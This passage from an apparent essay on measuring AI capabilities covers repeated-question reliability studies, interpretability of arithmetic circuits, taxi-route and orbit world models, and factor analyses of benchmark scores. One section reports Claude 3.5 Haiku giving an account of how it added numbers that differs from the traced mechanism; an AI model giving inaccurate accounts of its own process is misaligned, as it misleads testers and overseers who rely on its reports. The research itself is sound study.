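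*KLEAR* (2026) distinguishes a lack of knowledge from a failure to apply it, using Korean questions at three levels that require the same knowledge but increasingly demanding uses of it. For three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge made up 37.3% of the errors at the lowest level and 76.9% at the highest. Giving models the relevant knowledge fixed most errors at the middle level, but more errors remained at the highest. All eight models improved at the highest level when the prompt also explained how to apply the knowledge. If a model can do a task only after being told how to apply its knowledge, it had the knowledge but lacked something else the task requires.

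Explaining a concept generally seems easier for models than applying it. In a simple check, *CORE* (2025) found that models that had failed a mathematics exercise could usually describe the concept behind it accurately. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) found that giving models definitions could greatly improve their explanations without making their classifications more accurate.

A correct definition is still some evidence that a model can use the concept. In *KoAGE* (2026), a study of new Korean words, commercial models scored 96.0% on a second task for words they could define and 85.9% for words they couldn't, so they could also handle many words they were unable to define. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measures the gap that Hu and Frank found between the probabilities models assign to sentences and their explicit judgements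 of grammar. Among Google's Gemma 3 base models, in the languages with the most training data, that gap shrank from 0.473 for the smallest model to 0.070 for the largest. The gap between defining a concept and using it may also have shrunk with scale, so the 2025 failure rates may not apply to the models of late 2026.

### The same question many times

Repetition tests a concept in a cruder way, by asking the same question again. If a model has a 99% chance of being right on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting through 100 of them without a mistake is

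0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

So a model with an excellent score would fail at least once in nearly two out of three such runs. To have a 99% chance of a run without errors, it would need about 99.99% accuracy on each attempt.

An accuracy of 99% can also mean two different things. One model might have a 1% chance of getting any given question wrong, while another might always get 99% of questions right and always get the remaining 1% wrong. Testers can only tell these models apart by repeating questions. On 100 different questions drawn at random, both have a 37% chance of a perfect score. If a tester instead picks one question at random and asks it 100 times, the first model still has a 37% chance of a perfect score, but the second has a 99% chance.

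Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google applied this idea to easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). They wrote 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that should be equally hard. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Over half the questions include an image, and the models had no tools.

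Each model attempted every prompt six times. From the number of correct attempts, c, the researchers calculated the chance that four attempts picked at random from the six would all be correct. This chance is 1 if c is 6, 1/3 if c is 5, 1/15 if c is 4, and 0 if c is lower. Multiplying the results for the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all 16 picked attempts are correct, and the main score is the average over all families. A single wrong attempt among a family's 24 therefore cuts that family's contribution by two thirds.

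The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the score each model would have if it had the same independent chance of success on every attempt at every question.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right on all 16 attempts | Expected if errors fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
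| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The real scores are far above the calculated ones because errors cluster on particular questions. This is clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had an average chance of 97.9% of solving a question at least once in four attempts and 97.5% of solving it all four times. Nearly all its errors came from roughly 11 questions that it almost never got right. The slightly cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol solved more questions at least once (98.4%) but fewer every time (95.8%). Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six attempts and half from questions it sometimes got right.

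### Slips and blind spots

Kelly and colleagues conclude that frontier models rarely fail these tasks for lack of the underlying capability, because the top models solved nearly every family at least once. That standard is very low, since a model meets it with one correct answer in 16 attempts at four different questions. A model that always solved three of the questions and always failed the fourth would count as fully capable.

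The researchers' better argument is that a model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others in the family. If a model couldn't count objects at all, it should fail all four counting questions. But it may lack a narrower capacity, such as counting objects that partly hide one another. Hidden or overlapping objects played a part in 16% of the failures, according to a language model's classification of the errors. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 attempts at that variant, 78 were wrong, while the other three prompts together produced only 11 wrong attempts. Coincidental slips can't plausibly explain that. Either the variant requires something most models can't do, or it is harder than the researchers thought.

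Other failures look like slips. In 42 cases, a model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. More reasoning also helped with symbols and text, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but it added only about three points on questions about images. Refusals also counted as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of attempts, and its score would have been 67.4% if the refusals had counted as correct. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model that refuses hasn't tried, so a refusal isn't evidence either way about its ability.

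The questions were chosen to trip up models, so they don't represent everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four attempts, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd. Most of the 18 models in the results came out after the questions were written, so the selection didn't target those models in particular. Still, a score of 92.4% doesn't mean that a model is unreliable on 7.6% of easy questions in general.

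### How often a capable person succeeds

Unlike the potemkin experiment, this one had human participants. Four people attempted each original question, with pen and paper but no calculator or other tools, and typically took about a minute. They answered correctly 90.8% of the time on the questions in the final test. All four were right on 86 of the 136 questions, or 63%. That figure probably overstates how well people do, because the researchers had already discarded every question that fewer than three of the four had solved. GPT-6.2 Astra was right four times out of four on 97.5% of prompts.

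Four people making one attempt each is not the same as one model making four, and none of the people tried the variants. But the researchers attributed all 50 human errors to participants' mistakes rather than faulty questions. The participants were adults who can count and read, and no one would say they lacked the capacity because they missed one question in eleven. Having a capacity can't require success every time, because hardly anyone would meet that standard.

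Across the full set of 315 candidate questions, the kinds that were hardest for people tended to be easiest for models (rank correlation −0.64). People were least accurate on mathematics and reasoning and most accurate on images, and the order was reversed for models. The researchers chose the questions because they made models fail, which could distort the comparison. Even so, this result supports Mancoridis and colleagues' main premise more directly than their own experiment does. If different things are difficult for models, an exam that works for people because it covers what people find difficult may miss what models can't do.

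How reliable a capacity must be depends on its use. If a user can recognise a right answer at once, a model that succeeds one time in four is useful, since four attempts will produce at least one success about 68% of the time. If nobody checks the answers and each step builds on the last, even 99% reliability per step is poor over 100 steps. Extra attempts don't help with a blind spot, a question the model fails every time. A few successes also don't show that a model can answer a question reliably. Six correct attempts out of six are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate on that question as high as 39%.

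## Evidence from inside the model

If two systems give the same answers to every test item, as the column adder and the table of sums did, a tester can still look at how each one produces them. For the adder and the table, this would show, without another test, which one could handle longer numbers. Block thought that a machine's internal workings matter to whether it is intelligent. A tester has a more practical reason to look at them, because the rule a model follows determines how it will respond to new items.

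Nobody can read such a rule directly from a neural network. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers that each compute new numbers from the old ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these computations do.

One method is to train a small program, called a probe, to predict some fact, such as a taxi's location on a map, from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers delete some of the activations, replace them with activations from a different input, or add a pattern of their own, and then check whether the output changes as expected. With many such interventions, they can trace a *circuit*, a set of connected parts that accounts for most of the model's performance on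 a task.

### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the clearest case of a mechanism that supports a capacity in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small network to add modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0 to 112, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and soon got all of those right, but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

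Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network adds. It first turns each number into an angle. For some whole number k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents this angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two inputs using the standard identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

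This adds the two angles. The clock's wrapping round at 113 takes care of itself, because 113 steps make a whole number of turns. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by computing

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, which scores 1. If k is 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which widens the gap. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

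Interventions confirmed this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing all the others cut its error measure by 70%. The researchers also tracked how the method developed during training. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. It built the circular method between passes 1,400 and 9,400, with little change in its results on unseen pairs, and then shed the memorised answers. Training penalised large weights (the numbers that set the strength of a network's connections), which favoured the circular method because it needed smaller ones. The network had a perfect score on its training pairs for thousands of passes while its method changed from memory to calculation.

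Once we know the method, we can see why it works for every pair. But the researchers had also tested every pair, so the mechanism explains a success they could observe without it. The network can't take in a number above 112, so its capacity doesn't extend beyond those pairs. Large language models, by contrast, are untested on nearly all the cases they might meet. They are also far harder to analyze than this small network, which itself took a great deal of manual work.

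### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their methods seem much less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, the largest of which was Llama3-70B. They used problems such as 226 − 68, with numbers small enough for the models to process each as a single symbol. In Llama3-8B, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it solved. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers did most of the calculating.

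Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Another might respond whenever the first number is even. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to patterns like these, and called the whole collection a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Switching off neurons for several patterns that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons.

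Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models have neither memorised the sums nor learned a robust algorithm. But vague rules can combine to give an exact answer. If one rule limits the answer to numbers between 150 and 180 and another to numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are left. When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, it had enough relevant neurons, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. That looks more like an unreliable capacity than a missing one. The finding may also depend on how a model represents numbers. A model that represents 226 as one symbol can't easily work column by column, and the researchers accept that models that process single digits might use a different method.

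In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, Anthropic's researchers found something between a set of separate rules and the method taught in school. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a copy of the model that replaces its neurons with 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret. They traced how these features affect one another, then tested the results by intervening in the original model.

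To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. One makes a rough estimate, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into a sum of about 92. The other uses a memorised addition table for single digits, in which 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. People don't usually add this way, but the method is sound, because the last digit determines the answer if the estimate is within four of the true sum.

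When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This correctly describes the school method, but the tracing had found the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues argue that the model learned to describe addition from people's explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition by a separate process. A tester who relied on the model's account would have wrongly concluded that it used the school method.

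The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped the model predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year, 1995, from the journal's founding date. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model's use of one mechanism for problems that look so different is better evidence of a general ability than any number of right answers to "36 + 59".

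However, these are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their tools provide satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then reveal only a small part of what the model does. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers still have no single account of how language models do arithmetic, since some studies find that models use heuristics and others find more orderly, digit-by-digit methods.

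### Sums in words

If a model needs a certain mechanism to extend an ability to a new kind of problem, it should fail on that kind when it doesn't use the mechanism. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, September 2026) tested this on 13 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models attempted the same 2,000 problems in numerals and in words, for example "44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Their median accuracy was 87.4% in numerals, but 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

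For each model and format, the researchers found the 1% of units that most influenced the answers. On average, about a quarter of the units for sums in English were also among those for sums in numerals, compared with about one in seven for Spanish and one in eight for Italian. The models did better on the formats with more overlap. Models with more overlap also tended to do better on the English sums (a correlation of 0.75, though across only 13 models).

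On individual sums written in words, low use of a model's circuit for numerals predicted failure more reliably than heavy use predicted success. A model that hardly used the circuit almost always got the sum wrong. Heavy use made a correct answer more likely, but the model still often failed.

The model's uncertainty about its answer, a simpler measure, often explained correctness as well as use of the circuit did. In Llama-3.1-8B, circuit use explained 11.0% of the variation in which English sums were correct, and uncertainty explained 11.9%. In Spanish, the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%. The study also shows only which units two formats share. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show what procedure those units carry out.

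### A map of Manhattan

Evidence from outputs and evidence from inside the model can also support different conclusions. The best example began with *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to give taxi directions in Manhattan. The networks received a start, a destination and the turns so far, and had to predict the next turn. One was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with some random variation, and one on random wanderings. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and 97% of the first network's full routes were the shortest possible.

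Legal turns are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. The researchers illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore took pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A network that correctly represents its location should accept the same continuations after both routes. The three networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the third network's routes. It included streets that supposedly ran north-west but pointed east, and others that would have needed flyovers. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much more accurate.

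The problem also appeared when the researchers forced detours. When they replaced 1% of turns with the network's least likely legal turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%. A typical route had about 40 turns, so only around a third of routes would have included a detour, and a single detour was apparently enough to make this network fail.

Nearly all of this evidence is behavioural. The one internal test, a probe for the taxi's current position, gave a much more favourable result, with accuracy between 91% and 99%. Vafa and colleagues took this as a sign that existing tests could miss an incoherent map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) later raised another possibility, that a network with a good map might fail because it plans badly over long distances.

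Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the networks' internals in much more detail in *World Modeling in Transformers*. The table compares some of their results with the earlier ones. The last column gives the share of intersections that they could identify from the activations at least 90% of the time.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Score for accepting the same continuations | Valid routes with 10% detours | Intersections identified inside |
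|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with variation | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random wanderings | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The internal evidence supports the original conclusion about the first two networks, which could find excellent routes with a poor map. The third network had a very good map. To test whether it used this map, Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the pattern for the taxi's current intersection and added the pattern for another. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the right turn for the new position. Adding the pattern for a random intersection had this effect only 8% of the time.

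The network failed because it sometimes mistook one intersection for another. It represents about 4,500 intersections as patterns in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the patterns overlap. Its training rides started about nine moves from their destination, but rides in the test used to draw the map typically started 32 moves away. Far into these longer rides, the signal for the true position could become so weak that the pattern for another intersection was stronger, and the network then made a turn that was legal only at that other intersection.

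Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move. The share of long rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success under heavy detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. So the lost signal explains some of the failures. But the repaired network still failed on more than a quarter of the heavily detoured rides, which shows that it didn't have a dependable capacity to navigate even though it had learned the streets.

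### Orbits without gravity

Vafa led a second behavioural study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law that governs them. The researchers trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated sequences. The transformer's predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1.

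Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further on examples of the correct forces and had it predict others. They then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

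This comparison may be too strict a test of the network. The force on a planet depends directly on the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects its orbit, so it is difficult to infer from the positions. That wouldn't explain why the formulas were also wrong about how the force depends on distance. The researchers chose not to examine the network's internals, partly because internals are difficult to interpret and may not show how a model behaves on new data.

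*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the network's internal representations and found a likely cause of its failure to work out forces. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins, and at the start of training it had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. It had to learn this from the data and did so only roughly. The best linear fit between its representation of the bins and their true positions had an R² of about 0.86. A network that represents positions only roughly can't compute distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might contain a better map in a form their linear probe couldn't detect.

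The researchers then trained networks on continuous coordinates, with some noise added for stability. These networks learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done. When the researchers also restricted the network to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of forces. So the original failure came at least partly from how they presented the data, and is weak evidence that transformers in general can't learn such laws. The original network is still a good example of a model that makes near-perfect predictions without having learned the law behind them.

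### The same picture from different insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second by the usual method to reproduce the first one's picture.

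The first network represents the skull as symmetrical from an early stage and has separate parts for features such as the mouth. The second network's representation is a patchwork that becomes symmetrical only in the final layer. When the researchers changed single weights in the first network, the mouth opened or an eye winked, but the same kind of change in the second distorted the whole skull. They call the second skull an "imposter".

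Neither network is better for a user who only wants this picture, since neither fails on any input. The difference would matter to someone who wanted to build on them. Kumar and colleagues argue that a network that represents symmetry once and reuses it should learn other faces more easily. This is plausible, and it is relevant to language models because developers keep retraining them. But the evidence in the skull experiment comes from changing the networks' weights directly, not from training them on new pictures. The first network also came from many generations of images that people varied and selected, so it may be unusually easy to vary.

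The evidence that large models are organised like the second skull is mixed. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They infer that it used different mechanisms for different objects. That is possible, but six answers are too few to establish it, and nobody examined the model's internals. Tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a single feature used in sums, tables and citations, which is much closer to the first skull. The small overlap between sums in numerals and sums in words suggests that other models reuse their mechanisms less.

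### From a mechanism to a prediction

Researchers look inside a model to predict what it will do in cases nobody has tested, and there is some direct evidence that this works. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used internal features to predict whether a model's answers would be correct on tasks that included recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar inputs, features that played a causal role in producing the answer gave better predictions than features merely associated with correct answers. This supports intervening on a model's internals as well as reading information out of them.

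Testers can overestimate a model if they check only that it accurately represents the information a task requires, because it may still fail to use that information. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), researchers defined new meanings in a prompt and then set simple tasks that required them. Models whose activations clearly encoded the new meanings often failed to use them. The strongest commercial reasoning models of the time were also unreliable on one of the tasks, although the researchers could judge those models only by their outputs.

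A model's behaviour does not always have a single correct explanation, either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks so small that researchers could list every candidate explanation of how they compute simple logical functions. Several different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and several different algorithms passed the usual tests of fit. Testers wanted to look inside models because different rules can fit the same evidence, and the same problem arises when they try to identify mechanisms. One practical response is to accept any explanation that lets testers predict and control what the model does. That is reasonable as long as the rival explanations lead to the same predictions. If the predictions differ for an untested case, the tester can try that case next.

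## Statistical patterns across models and benchmarks

Tracing a mechanism takes a lot of work and usually explains one ability of one model. Scores are much easier to collect, and researchers now have them for thousands of models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. This is the main statistical evidence that scores reflect something general, because if they reflected only leaked answers and shortcuts peculiar to each test, a model's result in mathematics would be a poor guide to its result in law.

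Epoch AI measured this tendency across 17 benchmarks, any two of which had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. If scores roughly follow bell curves, two such benchmarks agree about which of two models is better a little over three times in four. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's analysis notes give these two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

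Some of this agreement comes from the choice of models. Nearly any benchmark will rank Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, above GPT-2 XL, from 2019, so benchmarks tend to agree when the models compared span many years. A buyer usually chooses between models released within a few months of each other, and benchmarks may agree much less on how to rank those.

### A small factor analysis

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that could produce a set of correlations. The method dates to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, which he called g, to explain this.

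Suppose many models take tests in mathematics, programming and law. The correlation is 0.72 between mathematics and programming, 0.63 between mathematics and law, and 0.56 between programming and law. Factor analysis assumes that a model's score on test i, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, is

xᵢ = λᵢ f + eᵢ.

Here f is the hidden factor, which varies from model to model, and λᵢ is the test's *loading*, which measures how strongly its scores depend on f. The last term, eᵢ, covers everything peculiar to that test, including errors of measurement. If these peculiarities are unrelated to one another and f also has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ. We can then solve for the loadings. For mathematics,

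λ² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81,

so its loading is 0.9, and the other two are 0.8 and 0.7. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for. The shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average.

With only three tests, a good fit proves very little, because three loadings can fit almost any three positive correlations. With a fourth test, the one-factor model can fail. If a debugging test has a loading of 0.6, its correlation with programming should be 0.48. If the correlation is actually 0.8, one factor isn't enough, and the analyst might add a second one for skill with code.

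### One large factor and a little Claudiness

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, describes earlier attempts to find such factors in language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The fit was poor, as they had expected with so few models. Ruan and colleagues (2024) applied principal components analysis, the related technique proposed for weighting benchmarks under the EU's AI Act, to data from 77 models. The first component, a weighted total of scores, captured about 80% of the variance.

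Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for openly available models, after removing redundant ones from an initial 3,862. They tried to group the scores using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of human cognition in which a general factor sits above broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. They found no acceptable statistical model with those divisions. The statistical model that did fit had one factor strongly related to every test (average loading 0.81) and a second that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

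The tests may therefore have a different structure in language models than in people. Psychologists can treat a person's reasoning and reading scores as partly separate because the two abilities vary partly independently across people. A model's reasoning and reading scores may not correspond to separate abilities.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal components analysis to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. A second component, on the borderline of statistical significance, was higher for models that were good at tasks such as operating a computer but weaker at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. The remaining components looked like noise. Many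 scores were missing, and the analysis filled the gaps using scores from the most similar models, which may make the data look tidier than they are.

| Analysis | Models | Average correlation between tests | Size of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 0.56 | 33% of the variance the tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 0.73 | 65.6% of the variance |
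| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | Not given | About 80% of the variance |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Not given | About half the variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 0.64 | 72% of the variance the tests share |

The percentages are not directly comparable because some are shares of all the variance and others are shares of only the variance that the tests have in common. But the positive correlations appear in very different samples.

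### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this regularity to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time of the Claudiness analysis. The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is then

1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

For instance, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 140 should score about 12%, a model at 150 should score 50%, and a model at 160 about 88%. Fitting all the numbers together lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark by using results from other models and benchmarks. This is useful because old benchmarks become too easy to distinguish between new models.

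The units are arbitrary, since Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a value is meaningful only in comparison with others. A highly specialised model can get a low value despite being very good in its own field. Developers who optimise for particular benchmarks can also make a model's value higher than its real capability warrants, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

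The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks used to build it. Much of that correlation arises because the index is fitted to those scores. A better test would be to predict scores on benchmarks that were not used to fit it.

### Why a common factor is not yet a capacity

A factor describes differences between models, whereas a capacity belongs to a single model. The ADeLe Team, researchers who favour a different method, point out that an ability shared by nearly every model of a generation produces no differences for the analysis to find. The same is true of an ability that nearly every model lacks. If all models failed to add two numbers ending in 7, the correlations between their other scores could be just as high, and no factor would reveal the fault.

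Test scores can correlate without a single underlying ability. Suppose performance depends on 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws equally on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 skills, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Godfrey Thomson raised an objection of this kind to Spearman's theory of general ability in 1916.

AI models' scores on different benchmarks could also rise together because of how companies work. Epoch AI's Claudiness analysis describes a "deep" world, in which one ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. It also describes a "contingent" world, in which each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them and developers with enough money do all the work. Training on the test task for many benchmarks at once would also make scores rise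 together.

Benchmark scores look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds. A buyer would want to know which world we are in, because only in the deep world does a high general score predict success on a task that no developer had prepared for. The analysis treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that has not leaked, but outsiders can't easily tell which benchmarks are unusual because they don't know what is in the training data.

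### How much of the factor is size?

Kearns suspected that the general factor was mostly a proxy for a model's number of parameters. Larger models do better on most tests, and researchers describe this pattern with *scaling laws*, formulas that predict performance from a model's size or the computation used to train it. People have no equivalent of model size, so the factor models psychologists developed for them leave it out. Ruan and colleagues did connect scores to scale, but they used principal components analysis, which has no separate term for measurement error. If one test has an awkward answer format, its effect ends up in the estimates of ability.

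Kearns used results from 4,395 models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, covering tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis found a dominant factor, and size accounted for 47% of the variation in it. Kearns then combined the two approaches. In the combined model, each capability depends on size,

capability = w · log(number of parameters) + remainder,

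and each score depends on several capabilities plus an error peculiar to the test. The model also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the fact that gains get harder near 100%.

The dominant factor then split, and three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Each started to rise at a larger model size than the one before. The first was strongest in simple counting and reading of formulas, the second in tasks such as sarcasm and judging causes, and the third in keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory and that the new factors are valid estimates of capabilities, as far as can be judged from these tasks.

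The thesis's own results don't support such a strong conclusion. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the factors split in nearly the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling caused the split and adding size changed little. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered their average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tests still had a good deal in common. A factor that rises with size could also reflect a real ability that size helps to cause. Children's arithmetic scores rise with their years of schooling, but that doesn't make arithmetic ability merely a stand-in for schooling.

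Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one of the 19 groups of questions at a time, fitting the combined model to the lower 80% of scores on the hidden group, and using it to predict the top 20%. Its average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for the method of Ruan and colleagues and 3.56 for a formula that used only model size. But the advantage over Ruan and colleagues' method was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single group of questions about the order of events. It is clearer that both methods predicted much better than size alone, so the scores contain information about models that their size does not.

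### Predicting success from what an item demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start with a list of abilities, whereas a factor analysis starts with scores and looks for abilities that might explain them. Their system, ADeLe, rates each test item on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other people's minds. A rating of 0 means the item makes no demand on that scale, and 5 or more means the demand is very high. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for working with quantities.

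GPT-4o rated the level of demand of 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on several scales, following written instructions with examples for every level. Its ratings agreed closely with those of five people on a sample of the items. The researchers then ran 15 models on the items and estimated each model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B's estimated ability in natural science was 4.3.

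This definition separates ability from performance on a particular set of items. Llama answered 62% of the natural science items correctly. If a tester filled the set with copies of the hardest items, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike a factor score or a value on the Epoch index.

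Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each model to see whether the ratings predict success. The program received the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard an item is to guess, and estimated the chance that the model would get the item right. The table compares these programs with two kinds that used the text of the question instead. Each number is the chance that a program gives a higher estimate to an item the model got right than to one the model got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

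| What the program used | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by a retrained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, as an average of word meanings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

These are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones. Predicting from a model's overall accuracy would score 0.5 on this task, because the prediction would be the same for every item.

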